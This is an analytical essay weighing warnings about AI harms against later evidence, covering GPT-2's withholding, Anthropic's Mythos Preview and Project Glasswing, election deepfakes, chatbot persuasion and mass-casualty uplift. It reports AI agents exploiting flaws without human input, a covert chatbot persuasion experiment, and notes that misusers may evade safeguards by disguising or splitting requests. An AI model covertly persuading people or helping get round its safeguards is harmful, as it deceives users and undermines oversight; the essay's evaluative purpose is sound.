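When a developer withholds an AI model as too dangerous, nobody can observe what people would have done with it. The closest substitute is to look at what people did with similar models that had fewer restrictions. This works well for GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, because two students soon published a copy. It works less well for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

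### GPT-2 and its staged release

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It could continue a news story for a page or more, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. At first, OpenAI published only a much smaller version.

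OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It didn't predict a disaster, and it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It mainly wanted to give people time to discuss the implications. Over the next nine months it released larger versions, while researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text.

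| Release in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no figure given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Meanwhile, OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and it found nobody sharing code for misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had started it, so the warning may have briefly increased interest in the misuse it was meant to prevent.

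In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. The lack of such evidence was a reasonable sign that amateurs weren't misusing GPT-2, but only a weak sign that skilled attackers weren't, because a state agency wouldn't discuss its plans on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but they had no good way to find out what those governments did next.

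### What the copies of GPT-2 show

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One of the replicators was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, using free computing power from Google. He planned to publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he kept it private, although he wrote in an *Addendum* that releasing it would have had less impact than releasing the original.

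In August, two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of GPT-2. They had never worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training the copy at about $50,000 in cloud computing. The students argued that OpenAI's delay offered little protection because so many people could do the same. They also thought defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

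For more than two months before OpenAI's final release, anyone could download a model about as good as the one it was withholding. OpenAI's August version was also public, and readers found its text almost as credible. If criminals had been waiting for text of this quality, we would expect some of them to have used one of these models. The monitoring found no sign that they did. After November they could also use the model OpenAI had withheld, and no large campaign built on GPT-2 seems to have come to light.

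Defenders didn't build good protection during the nine months, so withholding can't explain this by having given them time to prepare. OpenAI's best detector recognized text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so 84% of the posts it flags would be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

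A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't useful enough to criminals. It could produce convincing text. In one Cornell survey, 72% of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times, though a person had picked out the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also trained versions that wrote extremist propaganda. But Solaiman and colleagues found it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages without close human supervision, and a spammer who has to check every message saves little work. Withholding GPT-2 therefore probably averted very little harm.

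This is why critics cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, especially now that far more capable models are in everyday use. Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, has also become critical of it. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back on "wild-eyed technologists" who had made "some very confident claims" about safety and the future.

A defender can answer that the published warning was more hedged than its reputation suggests, and that a nine-month delay had few downsides. Other developers became more cautious too. The company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI held back some of their own models, and Leahy changed his mind, which is direct evidence that OpenAI's example and the debate around it affected what people released. OpenAI wrote in November that misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable. That is a conditional forecast about later models, so GPT-2's harmlessness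 doesn't test it. These are decent arguments that OpenAI decided sensibly given what it knew, but they don't show that the decision prevented any harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wrote that the fallout "could be severe". It gave access to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and offered up to $100 million of free use so that they and others could repair important software first. Like the Y2K program, Project Glasswing aimed to find and fix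 hidden faults before a deadline, but its deadline depended on when attackers got a similar model.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The full response was therefore two months of withholding, the repairs, and the safeguards.

| Evidence | If the warning was right | If the warning was wrong |
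|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of the model | It is well ahead of other models at breaking into systems | It is about as good as models already on sale |
| Flaws it found | Serious ones that earlier tools had missed | Mostly minor, false or already known |
| Attackers with a similar model and no safeguards | Many more successful attacks | Little change |

### Epoch AI's review

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw, for example to take control of a computer. An attacker needs both skills.

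Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation. It concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of them were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

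The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. In one of the institute's simulated attacks on a network, Mythos Preview completed every stage in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. The outside tests therefore support Anthropic's claims about exploitation.

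The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of newly published serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the new model arrived just as Anthropic gave many organizations a large budget for searching, which confounds the comparison. Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

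The program curl, which is widely used for transferring data, is a fairer test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity. The security company AISLE also reported that small models that anyone can download recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw may be much easier than searching a whole program for one, so this doesn't prove that the small models could have found those flaws unaided. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

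Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, published an explainer on Mythos's dangers within days of the model's announcement. After critics called the explainer alarmist, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Epoch AI's distinction suggests that both sides were partly right, because the advance was clear for exploitation but uncertain for discovery.

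### How much did Project Glasswing repair?

The published figures measure different things, and much of the argument about the project comes from mixing them up.

| Who counted | What the count covers | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, by May | Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Anthropic, April to July | Project Glasswing | at least 129,000 verified | no total given |
| Anthropic, to 2 November | Its own scans of open-source software | 37,966 candidates, of which it reported 5,087 | 629 |
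| VulnCheck, November | Anthropic's public ledger of those scans | 7,349 entries | 217 |

The Firefox figure comes from Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 129,000 from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and the 629 from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the lowest count, made by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, as the number of flaws publicly fixed after seven months of the project. Mozilla alone fixed more than that in one version of Firefox, so the count can't be the total for the whole project. There is still a discrepancy in Anthropic's records, since the dashboard and the ledger should roughly agree.

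Even by Anthropic's own figures, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws it reported to them. In May, Anthropic had attributed the slow start partly to the 90 days maintainers usually get to prepare a fix. It also admitted that many were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November, overload was the more convincing explanation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had complained in June that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

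Many of the reported flaws were also less serious than they first appeared. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had received 45 reports by November. Of the 34 he had checked, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor. Garrity also found 18 flaws that had already been patched before Anthropic reported them, so those repairs can't be credited to the project.

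Attackers never use most flaws, so repairing one doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was about 1.4% of the number published. If the 629 repaired open-source flaws were typical, attackers would have used about nine of them. But that rate reflects what attackers could do without a model like Mythos Preview, so it would be too low if the warning was right. Attacks on a single flaw in widely used software can also have thousands of victims.

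### What attackers did in the following months

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had used 14 (1.3%), close to the rate for all flaws. However, the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Garrity concluded that the impact had been "real but modest" and that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence.

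These figures are an early and rather indirect test. Less than three of the six months came after Anthropic's announcement, and attacks are often discovered long after a flaw is published. The number of published flaws was also still rising. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws from notable organizations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement.

By late September, attackers had exploited two of the 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing. At the usual rate we would expect about four, and we would see two or fewer by chance about 21% of the time. More importantly, we can't use this count to test the warning, because Anthropic had warned about what attackers would do with a model like Mythos Preview, and the attackers didn't have that model. The rate would also be low if the response had succeeded, with maintainers repairing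 the flaws and users installing the repairs.

The unrepaired flaws are more informative, as the unrepaired computers were in the Y2K case. On 2 November Anthropic knew of no fix for about 4,460 of the open-source flaws it had reported. If attackers aren't using these flaws, repairs can't be the reason. Either attackers can't find them, perhaps partly because Anthropic restricted the model, or the flaws aren't worth attacking. Attackers may also be using some of them without anyone noticing.

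Anthropic could help settle this by checking whether each previously unknown flaw that investigators discover in an attack was already on its private list, and publishing the number of matches. Many matches would show that attackers can find the same flaws without Mythos Preview, which would mean the backlog is dangerous and would weaken the case for withholding the model. Outsiders could eventually verify some of the matches, because the public ledger contains a coded fingerprint of each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most of the 37,966 candidates are not in the ledger, so outsiders would have to take Anthropic's word for any matches with those.

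Attackers did use AI more as the year went on. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that in the first half of the year, most of them used it to assist with familiar methods. In November, Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported on one system that attacked already patched flaws without human input. That month, AI agents also used a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labeling medical images, to gain full control of systems, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

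These attacks support the general warning that AI would make hacking easier. Their implications for Anthropic's response depend on which models the attackers used. If they used models that anyone can download, withholding Mythos Preview provided less protection than Anthropic had hoped. If they got around the safeguards on a leading commercial model, those safeguards failed in these cases but may have stopped many other attackers.

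The attacks on patched flaws also suggest that the repair campaign has a downside. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and the fix protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it. A project that produces hundreds of fixes in a few months therefore protects organizations that update quickly, but it may expose slower ones to attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

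### Comparing similar models with and without safeguards

A developer can test its safeguards by giving a model the same tasks with and without them. Anthropic did this in October with Claude Opus 5.5 and 50 simulated hacking tasks. The Hacker News reports that the model completed 34 tasks without safeguards. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked every task at the first request. The safeguards for security professionals whom Anthropic has vetted for defensive work blocked 46 tasks, and those for professionals it has approved to test systems by attacking them blocked none.

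This shows that the safeguards stop people who ask openly for help with an attack, but not how well they work against criminals who disguise their requests or split them into harmless-looking parts. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later, which left little time to test the new safeguards before the public could try to get around them.

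Anthropic's warning has not yet been tested by the release of a model that is as good at exploitation as Mythos Preview was in April and that anyone can download and run without safeguards. On the trend that Epoch AI measured, the leading developers would have reached that level by about November 2026 even without Anthropic's leap, though models that anyone can download usually arrive later. Once such a model is released, researchers could compare attacks on software that the Glasswing partners repaired with attacks on similar software that nobody had searched. If attacks rise sharply, but mainly on the unsearched software, the warning was right and the repairs helped. If they rise sharply on both, the warning was right but the repairs did little. If they barely rise on either, the warning was probably exaggerated, unless defenders everywhere have by then used the same models to fix their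 own code.

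## Did preparation stop deepfakes from disrupting the 2024 elections?

Election deepfakes have already undergone something like the test that Claude Mythos Preview has yet to undergo. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of something that never happened. Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that deepfakes would mislead voters. Governments and companies responded, and the elections passed without the disruption people had feared. Two years later, after some of the safeguards were gone, American campaigns paid to show deepfakes openly and on a large scale.

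The most prominent warning came in January 2024 from the World Economic Forum, which ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and wrote that AI was making it worse. The warning can't be scored as a forecast because it covered false information of every kind, gave no probability, and didn't predict that any particular election would be disrupted. Later that month, voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary.

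Within days, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded by banning AI-generated voices in automated calls, and sixteen states passed AI legislation (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). In February, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord against deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. Some image generators refused to make pictures of the candidates. Near the end of the American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election.

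### What researchers counted afterwards

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan judged whether anyone had meant to deceive in each of the 78 cases in a database that WIRED magazine had compiled from elections around the world. They had predicted before 2024 that AI wouldn't cause a "misinformation apocalypse", so they were in effect evaluating their own forecast.

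Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases they studied. A Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect real ones from government retaliation. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI.

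Other counts were low too. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral AI fakes during the 2024 British general election, and 11 during that summer's European Union and French elections combined. A list the German Marshall Fund started in September 2023 reached 133 cases worldwide. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during the year's major elections.

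All these counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed. Meta's percentage also depends on what the fact-checkers chose to examine, and Meta had an interest in a low figure. Hundreds of fakes may have circulated in private chat groups without reaching any list. But a fake usually has to reach many people to change a national election, and by then a journalist or a rival campaign will probably have seen it. The gaps therefore matter more for estimating the number of deepfakes than for judging whether one swung a large election.

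### Two explanations for the quiet

One explanation is that the preparation worked. Companies refused to make the worst images, laws and fines deterred people, and voters who had heard the warnings were harder to fool.

The other explanation is that the threat was exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes a lie easier to produce but not to distribute, which was always the harder part, and that false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them. Those people would believe the story without a convincing video, which would do little to persuade anyone else. On this view, extra fakes compete for the same small audience.

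| Evidence | If preparation worked | If the threat was exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes made without AI, which the AI safeguards didn't cover | They do serious damage, or would have done less than the deepfakes that the safeguards stopped | They do the same limited damage as before |
| Places with weaker safeguards | Deepfakes do more damage there | Deepfakes do little damage anywhere |
| Later elections with fewer safeguards | More deepfakes and more damage | More deepfakes but little more damage |

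Fakes made without AI were common. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued misinformation about the American election, found them seven times as often as AI-generated ones. Someone slowed a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, who then appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

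People may have used these simple edits partly because companies had made deepfakes harder to produce. But if a liar who can't get a deepfake uses an edited video instead, and it works about as well, the safeguard has averted almost no harm.

The most impressive statistic suggesting that preparation worked has the same problem. Meta reported that in the month before the American election, its image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Harris, Donald Trump and their running mates. As with blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, most of the people asking probably had no harmful purpose, and the others could use other tools. From August 2024, Grok, the chatbot on X, would make pictures of the candidates with few restrictions.

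The argument from cost is weaker for a campaign that needs many fakes. If someone wanted 10,000 versions, each addressed to a different voter, human editors charging $300 per version would cost $3 million, while an AI system might cost very little. In most of the 2024 cases in the WIRED database, people used AI for things they could already do without it, so these cases are poor evidence about a campaign that only AI would make affordable. The organizers of such a campaign would still have to get each version to the right voter.

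### The Biden call and elections abroad

The fake Biden call is the clearest case of an attempt to stop people voting. The FCC's ban came afterwards, so it can't explain why the call had so little effect. The FCC also fined the person responsible $6 million, which must have discouraged imitators. But as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, rules against such calls had existed for years and applied whether or not the caller used AI. An impersonator could have recorded the same message, and it could work only on people who believed the president was calling them. If the fine did prevent later calls, much of that effect came from ordinary telephone law.

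Elections abroad are a rough comparison group, because many of those countries had fewer safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no country where AI misinformation had as much impact in 2024 as people had feared. In India, people used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information. In Bangladesh, simple edits were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. In Indonesia, the most notable use of AI was a set of cartoon avatars that made Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likable. The avatars may have helped him win the presidency, but they weren't the kind of deepfakes people had warned about, and an illustrator could have drawn them.

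These comparisons favor the view that the threat was exaggerated, but not decisively, because spillover is possible here too. Companies such as Meta and Google operate in most of the world, so their safeguards may have protected voters in countries that had done nothing themselves.

Slovakia provides the strongest case that deepfakes can do harm. Two days before its election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss buying votes. It came out during a legal quiet period, when rebuttal was difficult, and his party lost a close contest. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, and other issues could easily explain it. But a dangerous deepfake would probably also be anonymous, hard to rebut and released just before a vote.

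### Which safeguards had gone by 2026?

The American midterms of November 2026 come closer to a test, because some of the response had disappeared by then. It didn't all disappear.

| Safeguard in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Industry accord | Its title covered only the 2024 elections |
| Professional fact-checking on Meta's platforms | Ended in the United States in 2025 |
| Chatbots that declined election questions | Voters could ask at least some chatbots about candidates |
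| Campaigns' own reluctance to use AI | Much weaker, especially among Republicans |
| State laws | More numerous |
| Federal law on AI in political ads | Still none |

Campaigns' reluctance to use generative AI may have mattered most. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, a November 2025 study found that political campaigns had been wary of it because they expected the press and the public to react badly. The warnings probably contributed to that fear, so it counts as part of the response to them. The fear was fading by the summer of 2026. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes attack ads that show candidates in compromising situations that never happened.

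The platforms had changed less than the campaigns. Meta and X still labeled some AI content, according to the Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. But Meta had ended its American fact-checking program, and with it the count behind its "less than 1%" figure, so nobody can repeat that measurement for the midterms.

By June 2026 the number of states with laws on AI-generated media that applied to political advertising had grown to more than 30, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a label, but they don't seem to have constrained campaigns much. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, the political scientists Ridout and Franz (2026) blame the patchwork of state rules for the many ads that carried no disclosure. *Political campaigns have poured $137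 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

Oregon passed its disclosure law in time for the 2024 election. In July 2026 OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported that officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost a Republican primary for Congress, had broken the law with a series of AI videos. OPB called him a test case. The law may have deterred some people in 2024, but it can't have done much by punishing them if its test case came two years later.

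### $187 million of AI ads

Many people quote the figure that campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. It appears in Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item that credits an article by Loreben Tuquero for the journalism institute Poynter. The figure very probably comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising, since it fits their running total.

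| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million |
| 12 November | no figure given | $187 million |

The May total comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), the September total from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October total from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The researchers looked for ads that carried an AI label, that journalists or an ad-tracking company had reported as using AI, or that their own staff recognized as using AI. They call their totals an undercount because it is often impossible to tell whether an ad used AI.

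The comparison with 2024 comes from the same group. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, gives the Wesleyan estimate for that year as $50,000. $187 million is 3,740 times that amount, which matches "more than 3,000 times".

That multiple is enormous mainly because campaigns had paid for almost no AI ads in 2024. It also leaves out most of the deepfakes people worried about that year, because they were social media posts and phone calls rather than paid ads. The 2026 total includes ads that AI only enhanced. Even with those ads counted, $187 million was less than 3% of all ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

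The totals do support the argument about distribution. The $137 million spent on 220 ads in October works out to about $620,000 per ad. Nearly all of that money paid for showing the ads to people, and AI had not made that any cheaper.

### Did the ads change any votes?

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), an NPR report, describes how little the ads seemed to have achieved. In the best-known example, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, won even though he was one of the most deepfaked politicians of the year. One ad from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee showed an AI version of him reading his old social media posts. The posts were real, but he never filmed the video, which was labeled "AI-generated" in small type in a corner.

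His victory alone is weak evidence, because nobody knows how he would have done without the deepfakes. They could have cost him a percentage point and he could still have won. Republicans also did badly across the country, and Republican groups were behind about 90% of the AI ads, so the ads would be associated with defeat even if they had helped. In Texas, only a third of the $89 million spent on Senate ads between 12 and 25 October favored Talarico, so Republicans' conventional ads didn't win the race for their candidate, Ken Paxton, either.

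A difference-in-differences study comparing areas that saw AI ads with areas that saw ordinary attack ads would be better evidence, and a randomized trial would be better still. Until someone publishes such a study, we can't rule out an effect of a point or two from the midterms alone. But the midterms are strong evidence against the idea that realistic fakes would overwhelm voters' judgment once campaigns had good tools and plenty of money.

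The ads may even have backfired. Talarico filmed a reply that showed him walking among television sets that played the attacks, and another of his ads carried the label "Made by humans, not AI". In a poll of 1,568 likely voters that Shuham cites, about nine in ten called it completely unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, even with a disclosure. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* refers to growing evidence that such ads can hurt the candidate they are meant to help.

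This hostility is compatible with a narrower version of the preparation argument, in which the laws and the accord did little but years of warnings taught voters to distrust AI videos and resent the people who make them. Researchers could test this by showing people the same deepfake after warning only some of them about deepfakes. If the warning doesn't change what they believe, public alertness probably wasn't what protected the elections.

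### Why open ads are an imperfect substitute

A campaign ad is less dangerous than the deepfakes people feared in 2024 because viewers can usually find out who paid for it, and they expect an attack ad to be unfair. It may also run for weeks, which gives the victim time to answer. The Slovak recording had no known author and left almost no time to respond. An anonymous fake can also be used to keep people from voting, by giving them a false date or inventing a threat at a polling station, which a campaign could hardly do under its own name.

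In another respect, the ads were a harder test of the skeptics' view. An anonymous faker usually struggles to reach many people, but the campaigns paid for a large audience. If deepfakes had been very persuasive and lacked only distribution, spending $187 million should have had a visible effect.

The midterms are therefore good evidence that widely seen video fakes don't easily change votes, but weak evidence about the effect of a late, anonymous fake in a close race. The most likely explanation for the lack of disruption in 2024 is that people had overestimated deepfakes. The safeguards probably prevented some nuisance and perhaps a few imitations of the Biden call. Earlier fears about faked media also support this explanation. People had similar fears before the 2020 American election, and OpenAI cited the risk of misleading news when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. In 1912, a bill in Congress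 would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent.

### Harms that election results don't show

Deepfakes can do harm without changing who wins an election. Four of the 78 cases in the WIRED database were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians. People also use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. A warning that deepfakes would hurt people was therefore correct, even if the warning about elections was wrong.

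Deepfakes also make real evidence easier to deny. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", because it benefits people who want to dismiss embarrassing but genuine footage as AI. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at an airport near Detroit was an AI fake. Journalists could easily refute him because many witnesses had seen the crowd and other cameras had recorded it. They might not have been able to refute a similar claim about the only recording of a private conversation. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts feared the same problem in the midterms, with voters starting to doubt what was real.

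Warnings about deepfakes can add to this problem. Suppose voters see 1,000 political clips, of which 20 are fake. After a public campaign about deepfakes, they reject 15 of the fakes but also wrongly reject one in ten of the real clips, or 98 in total. Whether the campaign does more good than harm depends on how much harm the fakes would have done, and the evidence from 2024 suggests that most would have done little. The harm from rejecting real clips counts against whatever harm the response averted, just as damage from faulty Y2K repairs does.

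Election results can't measure this loss of trust. Researchers would have to show people a mixture of real and fake clips every year and record how often they believe the fake ones and reject the real ones. A rise in rejected real clips would mean that deepfakes, or the warnings about them, had done harm in an election that seemed to go well.

### Persuasion by chatbots

The warnings before 2024 focused on fake pictures and recordings. Experiments in 2026 suggest that AI may change minds more effectively through conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

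This weakens part of the case that the threat was exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it would be extremely hard, with or without AI, to convince people of false information that contradicts their views. The experiments didn't test that exact claim, since an argument can persuade without being false. But they show that people's opinions are less fixed than the demand-based explanation suggests.

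Hidden persuasion by a chatbot, though more frightening than open persuasion, was much weaker in one experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

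Open persuasion still reaches only voters who are willing to talk with a chatbot, but more voters now start such conversations themselves. Shuham reports that around 200 campaigns in the midterms used a tool called CampSight to monitor what chatbots tell people who ask about the candidates. The tool's operator thinks these answers already influence the positions that candidates take. If 10% of voters discussed a ballot measure with a chatbot that argued for one side, and this raised their support by 7 points, a third of the effect in the experiment, overall support would rise by 0.7 points, enough to decide a close vote. If different chatbots argued for different sides, much of the effect would cancel out.

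## Do safeguards explain the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks?

The United States holds national elections every two years, so researchers can check warnings about deepfakes fairly often. Attacks with biological and similar weapons are so rare that long periods without one are normal, whether or not AI has made such attacks easier.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, considers attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause at least 100 casualties. To count as AI-enabled, such an attack must also have involved significant help from an AI system, beyond what a search engine offers. As of early December 2026, no publicly known attack met this definition. Recent commentary, including *Experts warn of threats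 of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) and *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), also treats such attacks as a future danger. Panjabi calls for action before a crisis. Investigators could still discover that AI had helped with an attack that nobody has linked to it.

Attacks that meet a lower threshold have already happened. In February 2026, eight people died in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, and the attacker had used ChatGPT. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026), a Czech news report, says the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or commit violence, with more than 70 deaths in total. CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) describes an American case in which prosecutors said the accused had asked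 the chatbot for "fantasy stories" about killing his family.

These cases show that violent people use chatbots, but not that chatbots made the violence possible. Shooting someone takes little technical knowledge, and many of the attackers might have done the same without AI. The warnings about mass casualties depend on uplift, which matters most for weapons that are hard to make.

### Why an attack might not happen

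To carry out a mass-casualty attack with AI's help, someone has to want to, find a model capable of helping, and get past its safeguards. They also need the practical skill and materials to act on its advice, and have to finish before the police or a suspicious supplier stops them. If any of these conditions isn't met, no attack happens. Some people may also have everything they need but not have finished yet.

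Several of these barriers can exist at once, and how much each one matters depends on how strong the others are. Suppose 100 people a year ask a chatbot for help with a mass-casualty attack, its safeguards stop 90 of them, and 1 in 200 of those who get help would complete the attack. On average, there would be one attack every two years without safeguards and one every 20 years with them. If only 1 in 20,000 would complete it, the safeguards reduce the rate from one attack every 200 years to one every 2,000. They stop 90 people a year in both cases, but in the second there would probably be no attack in an 80-year lifetime even without them.

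### Plots before chatbots

Gupta and colleagues summarize figures from a database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to use such weapons. The figures leave out vague plans and people who only wanted to make threats.

| Weapon | Plots | Plots in which someone used the weapon | Attacks with 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
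| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

Researchers described this database in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so most of these plots probably did not involve chatbots. The absence of large biological attacks therefore long predates AI safeguards. These figures omit one well-known exception from 1984, when members of a religious movement in Oregon gave about 750 people food poisoning, though nobody died.

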